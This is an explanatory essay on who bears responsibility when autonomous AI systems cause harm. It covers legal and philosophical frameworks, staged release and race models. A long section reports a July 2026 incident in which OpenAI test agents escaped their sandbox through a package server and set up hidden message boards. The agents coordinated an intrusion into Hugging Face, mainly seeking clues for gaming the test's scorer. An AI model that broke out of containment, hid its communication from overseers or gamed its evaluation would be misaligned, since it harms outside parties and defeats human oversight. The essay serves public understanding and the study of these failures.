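# When a Developer's Autonomous AI System Causes Harm: Release, Containment, Disclosure and Responsibility

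## The parties, the terms and the kinds of responsibility

The responsibility of AI developers for autonomous systems is a legal and ethical question about who must answer, and for what, when an AI system acting without human instruction harms people outside the company that built it. Suppose a company tests how well its newest model can break into computers by giving it a hacking exercise on a closed network. During the exercise, the model finds a way onto the internet and breaks into the servers of an unrelated business. Nobody told it to, and nobody at the company notices until later. The business has lost data and a week of work, and it wants to know who will answer for the loss. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

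### The terms

An agent is an AI model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. The think tank Interface points out in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) that nobody programs an agent's route to its goal in advance, so even the people who built it find its behaviour hard to predict.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Testers often switch off some of the model's safeguards first, because they learn little about its hacking skill if it refuses to hack. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from reaching outside systems. In the opening case, the model runs in a sandbox without its usual safeguards, so preventing outside harm depends almost entirely on the sandbox.

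Release means giving more people access to a model, from a few chosen testers to the general public. The widest form of release is open weights, where the developer publishes the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it. In the opening case, the stranger came to harm before the company had released the model to anyone.

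### Who controls what, and who knows what

The developer trains the model and decides how to test, use and release it. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, says the developer controls factors such as the training data, the extent of training, the design and the safeguards, and concludes that it is generally the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In the opening case, the developer also chose the exercise and switched off the safeguards. But the developer's knowledge is limited. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so good behaviour in earlier tests may be poor evidence of how a model behaves now.

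Developers sometimes bring in an outside firm to build or run a test. That firm controls the sandbox, including its network settings, its software and the list of addresses the agent may reach. The firm probably knows the sandbox better than the developer does, but is less familiar with the model. An escape can go unnoticed because each assumes the other is watching for it.

The maker of the software whose flaw let the agent escape is also a party. It controls the code and the repairs. It may not know about the flaw, in which case security engineers call the flaw a zero-day, and it very likely does not know that anyone is relying on its product to contain a model with hacking skills.

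A deployer uses a model in a product or service and decides which accounts and permissions it gets. A user sets the task. Herbosch proposes that users be responsible in proportion to what they can understand. On this view, a doctor who relies on an AI tool while fully aware of its error rate cannot leave all the responsibility with the developer. The opening case has no outside deployer or customer, only the company employee who started the exercise.

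The last party is the victim, which controls only its own passwords, updates and alarms. It also knows the least of all the parties. Its logs may show an intruder without showing that the intruder was software or whose software it was. Interface regards this invisibility as an obstacle to holding anyone accountable.

British law on self-driving cars is one possible model for dividing responsibility along such a chain. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, as Interface describes it, the manufacturer or software developer, not the person in the car, is criminally liable for how the car drives itself. Interface applies the same principle to AI agents, proposing five levels of autonomy, with developers bearing more of the liability as users lose control. The opening case would be at the highest level. But Interface divides everyone into developers and users, so its scale would be little help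 with the difficult disputes in this case, which would be between the developer, the testing firm and the software maker.

### Hart's drunken sea captain

People who argue about responsibility for AI often mean different things by the word. In a 1967 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses and illustrated them with an invented sea captain, whose story Karin Boxer analyses in a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain had role-responsibility for the safety of his passengers and crew. On his last voyage he drank himself senseless night after night, and the ship sank, killing everyone else aboard. He had causal responsibility for the loss because he caused it, although he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. He also had capacity-responsibility, since doctors considered him responsible for his actions despite rumours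 that he was insane. Hart's fourth sense, liability-responsibility, covers both legal and moral responsibility. Criminal and civil proceedings found the captain legally responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths as well.

Role-responsibility consists of the duties that go with a position, and Hart used "position" loosely enough to cover two climbers who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. In the opening case, the relevant position is held by whoever had the job of keeping the agent inside. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which applies Hart's scheme to AI, proposes that such a job should be clear, appropriate to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A manager who tells an engineer to secure the sandbox and also to finish the test by Friday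 regardless has assigned duties that may conflict. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical systems, mentions simpler failures, in which duties are unassigned, duplicated or never communicated.

For causal responsibility, Porter and colleagues use what lawyers call the NESS test, under which a cause is a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm, and the set would not have been enough without it. In the opening case, the set might contain the agent's behaviour, the company's decision to switch off the safeguards, the flaw in the sandbox software, and a weak password at the business. If the break-in would have failed with any one of these missing, all four are causes, including the victim's password. "The AI did it" is then true in the way that "the storms did it" may have been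 true of the ship, but it does not settle who should pay. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of both moral responsibility and legal liability, but it is not sufficient for either.

Capacity-responsibility is the possession of ordinary powers of understanding, reasoning and self-control. We can normally presume that the humans in the chain have it, but most philosophers deny that the agent does, though for different reasons. Porter and colleagues deny it because they claim AI systems "cannot choose not to act as they do". That seems too quick, because a model can refuse a request on one run and comply on the next, which at least resembles choosing. The dispute is about whether that resemblance is enough.

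Gardner (2008) offers a different criterion in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*. He argues that to be responsible in the basic sense is to be able to answer the question "Why did you do that?" with a justification or an excuse, even a bad one. If someone knocks a man into a bystander, the man has no such answer; for the purposes of the explanation, he might as well have been an object. A language model is hard to classify under this criterion because it can nearly always print a fluent answer, but the reasons it gives must also be ones that guided its conduct. A model's printed explanation is weak evidence that they did.

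### Blame, accountability and liability

Hart's term "liability-responsibility" still covers too much. Cane (2016) divides it into attribution, accountability and liability, and a similar division is useful here.

Moral blame is a judgement that someone did wrong and deserves reproach for it. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) gives three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: the person had some causal control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act differently. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or to bear a penalty for it. The three often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

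The law often holds people liable without blaming them. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) cites strict liability, where the victim need not prove carelessness, and vicarious liability, where one party answers for another's wrong, as when a blameless employer may have to pay for an employee's.

People can also deserve blame without being legally liable. A woman who could easily save a drowning stranger but walks on deserves blame, yet in most common-law countries she has no legal duty to rescue him. Similarly, if a company's carelessness with an AI system causes an applicant to miss out on a job and its earnings, the applicant may have a just grievance but still struggle to win compensation, because courts are wary of claims for purely financial losses.

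A person can be accountable because of the office they hold, even if they are neither to blame nor liable. Cane argues that role-responsibility rests on authority and power, not on physical or mental capacity. On that view, a chief executive may have to explain an incident to a parliamentary committee although she did nothing wrong and owes nobody any money. Conversely, a company can pay a confidential settlement and never explain itself, and a stranger who downloads open weights and strips out the safeguards may be thoroughly blameworthy, yet nobody can sue them or call them to account because they are anonymous.

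The business in the opening case may want compensation, an explanation, and an admission that somebody did wrong. A civil court can order compensation, and a trial may bring out much of the explanation, but a court cannot make anyone sincerely admit wrongdoing.

### Why nobody can sue the agent

The business cannot bring its claim against the agent itself. Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has settled the question. When an object does damage, lawyers trace the damage to a subject, such as the manufacturer of a machine or the owner of a dog, or else call it an act of God. Some cases, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), name an object as a party, but they do so to let a court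 dispose of property whose owner is absent or unknown, not to hold the object responsible.

The position is the same in English law. The law firm Bird & Bird reported in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes consultation on its Legal Statement on Liability* that the Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, began its draft statement on AI harms from the premise that AI has no legal personality and so cannot itself be responsible for physical or economic harm. Claimants must therefore bring their claims against people and businesses.

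Some lawyers would consider giving AI systems legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name and to sue and be sued. Companies already have it. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, discussed extending it to AI systems in *AI and the Law* (2025), a paper that makes no reform proposals. According to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025), the Commission was concerned about "liability gaps", in which no human or company is liable for harm that an AI system caused. The Commission also thought that current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant legal personality.

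Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person: fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates and can abolish, and non-fictional persons, such as human beings, whom the law recognises because of what they already are. They worry about later, more human-like systems, and accept that courts may manage today's liability disputes while treating AI as an object. Herbosch likewise thinks that today's agents are similar enough to ordinary products for existing law to handle them with some adjustment.

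The main objection to legal personality for victims is that it could shield the developer. Shipowners have long put each ship in a separate company so that a claim over one ship cannot reach the rest of the fleet. A developer could do the same with its agents, leaving a victim with a judgment against a defendant that has no money. Legislators could require the agent to carry insurance, or keep the developer liable alongside it, but the victim's protection would then come from the insurance or the developer, and it is hard to see what the agent's legal personality would add.

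California has addressed a narrower version of this worry. Supporters of a bill there told Governor Gavin Newsom, in a letter on the University of San Diego's website (2025), that companies should not be able to shift blame to machines they had designed to operate autonomously. The resulting provision, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Other defences remain available. In a Californian court, the developer in the opening case could still argue that the escape was unforeseeable, or that the testing firm was at fault for leaving the agent a way out.

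### How much harm so far

AI agents have broken into computer systems, and the Hugging Face intrusion is the best-known case. These were separate breaches, each with an identifiable victim.

Most of the deaths cited in the public debate involve chatbots rather than autonomous systems. A chatbot produces text, which a person may or may not act on. When New York restricted chatbots for minors in October 2026, supporters cited cases in which chatbots had allegedly pushed teenagers towards suicide (El Cronista, *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*, 2026). In the same month, eight American states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws for allegedly hurting children and deceiving adults (Boston 25 News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Some families have also sued over individual deaths, and each has to prove that the chatbot contributed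 to the death.

As of the end of October 2026, there was no publicly documented case of an AI agent killing large numbers of people through its own actions. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that some risks from the most capable systems were already causing documented harms, while others remained uncertain but could be severe.

Older kinds of automation, by contrast, have contributed to many deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard after mistaking it for an attacking military aircraft. Two warships nearby had identified the plane correctly, but their captains did not object because they assumed that the cruiser's automated defence system gave its crew information they lacked. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software pushed the aircraft's nose down without any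 command from the pilots. The software was following fixed rules that engineers had written, and did not work out its own way to reach a goal as an agent does. In a smaller set of accidents in the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave massive overdoses to six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner traced the accidents to software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and neglected accident reports, and still found it hard to blame a single person.

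## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service, and stayed for about three days. Nobody at OpenAI told them to, and the company didn't find out for about a week that its own agents were responsible. The fullest record is a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, and most of the dates below come from it. The report is OpenAI's account of its own conduct, but it can be partly checked against accounts published by Hugging Face and two outside research groups.

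### The test and the models

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must build a working attack that uses the flaw to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI ran the test without the filters its products use to block hacking requests.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct access to the internet. Because agents often need to install software, OpenAI let them fetch it through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory could reach the internet, so an agent that got control of it could reach the internet too.

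Two models took part. The main one was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. It was about as large as OpenAI's public model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A small number of staff used it for research, and OpenAI never meant to release it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, running with reduced safeguards. The internal model, which no customer had used, caused most of the harm, and a safety rule that takes effect only on release would not have applied to it.

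### The warnings, May to early July

Agents had been looking for ways out for two months. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave one agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. On 12 May another agent, which was missing a file, left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, so agents that were supposed to work separately could now exchange messages.

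By 26 May agents had used Artifactory to get onto the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw several instances of disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI does not identify the team or describe what it did with the information.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that its agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised against stopping the run as unnecessary. The agents continued for another week, until their traffic took Artifactory offline on 4 July.

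On 5 July, responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised account and other signs that an intruder had administrator control. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and over the next day blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or see its significance. But a team at the company had seen it in May, and responders had described it on 27 June.

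Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The repairs had closed one route out and deleted the agents' messages, but they could not change what the internal model had learned. It had been in training during the weeks when it had access to the message board and the internet.

### The intrusion, 8 to 13 July

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight, Universal Time, on 8 July. That evening one of them set up a new message board, and others soon found it. On 9 July agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and began using it as an outside base. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board.

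The break-in began early on 11 July. Agents exploited flaws that Hugging Face did not know it had, first to read confidential data and then to run their own commands on its servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Nobody at OpenAI knowingly stopped any of the agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) suspect in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that an external process killed them, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

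### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish, that the company did not know which model was behind it, and that it had informed law enforcement. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, the company first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

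OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer wanting to know whether the intruder had touched its data.

The alert that led to the discovery of who had attacked Hugging Face was about agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Some of these agents ran on another internal model, and they had used keys and code left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access. The monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own clean-up, and had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is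 that OpenAI learned it was the attacker while trying to warn the victim.

OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. By 23 July it had locked away the weights of the main model and closely related models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found another version from the same family and shut that down too. It also delayed other large training runs.

### The damage

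By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle datasets on its site. They took full control of at least one machine, copied four private code repositories and obtained limited internal data. They also collected passwords and keys to Hugging Face's cloud accounts, its internal network and its staff messaging system. One agent altered a private repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but the change never reached production.

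The agents accessed little customer data. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later technical account in which Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets. The datasets' names suggested a link with ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. The only customer records the agents read were technical data about searches. Hugging Face had already checked the software it publishes and found it clean.

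In a July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents took over a Modal customer's application, but Modal confirmed that they had not compromised its platform. OpenAI maintains that the incident did not affect its own customers' data or how its products worked.

Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and it advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Neither its first disclosure nor OpenAI's report gives the cost of this work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

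### The METR and Redwood review

OpenAI invited two research groups: METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the models' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which had some 1.2 million entries, mostly file fragments. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

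OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them communicated on the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these later joined the attack. Once it was under way, over 90 per cent of the agents active on the board took part. Roughly 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the internal model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

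The agents turned out to have gone into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In July OpenAI had explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. But within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise without solving it. They had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag.

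They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks days earlier by submitting what they already had.

This finding rests largely on the agents' messages and printed reasoning, but their conduct also supports it. If they had only wanted answers, they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face more than two days after getting them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, acknowledges that agents kept attacking when they already had the correct flag. It also prints some of their reasoning, including one agent's description of the attack as "arguably unauthorized". When another agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, a third posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

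The review has serious limits, most of which the researchers describe themselves. They had far too much material to read, so they relied for much of the analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI chose the dates under review, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove anything that was not already public. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well it had investigated.

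### OpenAI's explanation and what it leaves out

OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour largely to training. Its models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the exercise that let it copy the original, and the good score it received made similar cheating more likely. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed its records and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs used to produce the main model.

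Two other features of the training and testing made this worse. OpenAI had trained its models to share work with one another through an approved tool, and it believes they carried this habit into settings where it had switched the tool off. In addition, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 exercises. These were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to end up on the board. OpenAI had given some agents far more room than its products allow, to find the limits of their skill, and had in effect set them to work for days on problems that may have had no solution.

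OpenAI's own chronology makes it hard to accept the company's description of the incident as an outlier caused by a rare and unexpected combination of events. The agents of 8 and 12 May had also turned to Artifactory when they could not complete their tasks. Axios also reports that, the day before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, the company had described a separate incident in which an unreleased model escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

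The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It claims that its monitoring, which it has since expanded, would now have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but an attack the company has already studied is much easier to detect than a new one.

Outside critics have focused on what the technical report omits. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents, any code, or the messages they sent one another. However, OpenAI's summary quotes several of the messages, and Wijk and colleagues report the gist of the prompt, in which OpenAI told the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

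The missing evidence on causes is harder to replace. The Decoder reported that METR had argued an independent investigation should examine whether particular training runs produced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would fix it. The review that OpenAI agreed to covered neither question. So far, OpenAI's own statements are the only support for the claims that training was to blame and that the new safeguards will work.

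OpenAI also says very little about the people involved. It often gives the time of the agents' actions to the minute, but it covers the advice of 27 June in one sentence, without giving a reason for it. It doesn't say who decided to resume testing on 7 July, or what that person had been told. Anyone judging whether the staff acted reasonably would need this information.

### What OpenAI knew and what it controlled

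OpenAI knew by 17 July that someone had attacked Hugging Face, but there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew before 20 July that its own agents had done it. By 5 July its responders knew that something in the test environment had seized administrator control of a system, and they had known for more than a week that ExploitGym agents were using that system to get into the network. They may not have expected the agents to attack an outside company, though there had been signs of this too. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had used Hugging Face users' leaked credentials on 13 May and again on 26 May, when they created files and small programs on the site. OpenAI does not say whether anyone noticed at the time. If someone did, it would be much harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the July attack.

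OpenAI had more control over events than anyone else. It trained the model, switched off the filters, set the exercises, ran Artifactory on its own machines, and was the only party that could have called off the test. No outside testing firm or customer was involved. Other parties also contributed to the harm. JFrog's software had serious flaws, and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that JFrog's notes on a later version list eight vulnerabilities. Hugging Face also had flaws, and some of its users had left their credentials in public view. But OpenAI did not tell JFrog about the first flaw in its software until 6 July, and it gave Hugging Face no warning before the attack.

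The agents did much less harm than their access would have allowed. Hugging Face supplies models and datasets to many other organisations, so an intruder who tampered with them could have harmed everyone who downloaded them. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with either. The agents were looking for clues about a scorer, and tampering with other people's models would not have helped their search.

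## What release means and what pushes developers towards it

OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Yet the public argument about dangerous models is largely about whether and how soon a developer should release them, that is, let other people use them. Release is a matter of degree, and developers often have reasons to widen access further or faster than outsiders would like.

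### The steps from internal use to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open, mainly by the technical means of access. For questions of responsibility, it is more useful to classify release by who has access, which gives five steps: the developer's own staff, outside testers, vetted customers, the public with safeguards, and anyone through open weights.

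When only staff have access to a model, they can study it, test it and use it for the company's own research. Solaiman notes that people outside a small group may not know the model exists. The developer can switch it off at any time, though this does not undo anything the model has already done.

Outside testers bring skills the developer lacks, and they may be more willing to report bad news. The developer can end their access but cannot take back what they have learned. Because the developer chooses the testers, those who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their reports. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early testers instead.

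Vetted customers use the model for real work after the developer has checked who they are and what they want it for. The developer can revoke an account but, Solaiman warns, cannot fully monitor whether customers share their passwords or screens with people it has not approved.

A public release with safeguards lets anyone use the model through a website or a programming interface, while the model stays on servers that the developer controls. The developer can filter requests, limit how many each user makes, watch for suspicious patterns and withdraw the model. Withdrawal prevents future use, but a user who has already obtained working attack code keeps it.

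With open weights, the developer loses these controls. Users can remove the filters and run the model unmonitored. The main practical limit is hardware, since the largest models need more computing power than most people have. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes this kind of release from a fully open one, in which the developer also publishes the source code, training data and other components, though the developer cannot reverse either kind.

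A model's weights can also become public without the developer intending it. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers before publishing the weights, and according to Solaiman the weights leaked 12 days later. Any release plan that requires the weights to stay private therefore depends on the developer's security.

The same model can be at two steps of release at once. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos. Asking simply whether Anthropic has released that model would therefore be misleading.

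### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. In February, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would not publish the trained model because of concerns about malicious use. OpenAI instead published a much smaller version with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

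OpenAI worried that people would use the larger versions of GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others by email or mass-produce abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company used the delay in releasing them. Researchers at Cornell University studied how easily machine-written propaganda deceives people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. OpenAI watched online forums and found some talk of misuse but hardly anyone attempting it, though it acknowledged that state-backed groups would be much harder to observe.

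People disagreed at the time about whether the caution was justified. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) argued for publishing the full model, saying that this side of the debate had received little thoughtful attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could make sustainable progress only if researchers considered how people might misuse their models. The lack of visible misuse doesn't settle the matter, because the danger may have been small from the start or the delay may have helped.

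OpenAI published GPT-2's weights at each stage of its release, so it could stop before the next stage but could not undo an earlier one. In the staged releases of 2026, developers widen access to a model on their own servers and can still reverse most of what they do.

### Why a company might release too early

Suppose a company can release a model now or wait until it has done more safety work. Let *G* be what the company gains by releasing now, *p* the probability that the early release causes serious harm, *H* the total cost of that harm, and *f* the fraction of the cost that the company itself would bear. A company that considers only its own interests will release when

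*G* > *f* × *p* × *H*

From the point of view of everyone affected, early release is worthwhile only when

*G* + *B* > *p* × *H*

where *B* is the benefit to everyone else. Suppose the company would gain $100 million, the chance of harm is 1 per cent, the harm would cost $50 billion, and the company would bear a tenth of it. The company's expected loss is $50 million, so it releases. But the total expected loss is $500 million, and the release makes people better off overall only if everyone else gains more than $400 million from it.

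They might, since a model that helps thousands of businesses repair their software could easily be worth that much. A company can also make the opposite mistake and withhold a model that would do much good but earn little. The inequality shows only that the company's own calculation is a poor guide to what is best for everyone. Legal liability is one way to raise *f*.

Several pressures raise *G*. The most obvious is revenue, since a finished model earns nothing from customers until it is released. Plans to sell shares to the public add pressure, because investors will pay more for a company whose products are ahead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI was itself raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its own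 listing until the next year. The timing does not prove that either share offering affected the release, and a company about to sell shares also has much to lose from a public disaster.

Competition makes delaying a release more expensive. Developers publish their results on the same tests, so business customers can compare products and switch. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI advertised that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on professional tasks at a fraction of the cost. A developer whose product has fallen behind may lose customers every week that it holds back a replacement.

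Customers also press for fewer restrictions after release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users that safety checks on GPT-6 Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and promised to keep adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. A check that stops many harmless tasks will draw many complaints, but if it also stops an attack, the intended target will probably never know. OpenAI also reports that tighter security in its own research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

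Governments can add to the pressure. The White House titled its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*, and American officials often argue that a slowdown would let China catch up. Developers may therefore expect the government to welcome fast releases and do little to punish hasty ones. But the same government can also hold a model back. According to Anthropic's page on its Mythos models, export controls applied to Claude Mythos 5, and the company restored access for a set of American organisations only after the government approved.

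Researchers, smaller companies that cannot train large models, and people who distrust the leading developers also demand openness. A developer with few paying customers may have commercial reasons to agree, because if it publishes the weights, it gives up little revenue and other people will build products around its model.

### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition can lead teams to cut precautions even when every team regards a disaster as a total loss.

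In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams do not care who wins, and when it is 1, they regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

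Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. The cut also costs it *ε*/*n*, because its own lower safety matters only if it wins. The teams have no further reason to change course when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

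*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. Halving the teams' hostility lowers the chance to 60 per cent for five teams and leads two teams to choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

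Their most surprising result is that knowing more about capability can increase the risk of disaster. For two fully hostile teams, with *μ* set at 2 so that capability matters more to winning than skipping precautions does, the formula gives no risk if neither team knows anyone's capability. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if both know everything. In that last case, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that can see a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. Today's developers are probably nearer to full knowledge than to complete ignorance, since they publish their test scores beside those of their rivals.

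These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real companies. The model also assumes a single race with one winner. In 2026 the leading AI models replaced one another within weeks or months, so a company that skipped one round could compete in the next and lost less by waiting than it would in the model. But the model's teams count a disaster as the loss of everything they value, whereas a real company may expect other people to bear most of the damage and so take more risk.

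### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can release too many systems even if none of them is greedy or hostile. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and any one of whom can take an action that affects them all. If the action is a mistake, most of them may see that it is, but it will still go ahead if one person misjudges it.

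Suppose five developers can each publish the weights of a model that would do more harm than good. Each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication to be safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five don't publish is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 41 per cent. With ten developers, it is about 65 per cent. In general, for *N* developers who each have a probability *q* of making the mistake, the chance is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

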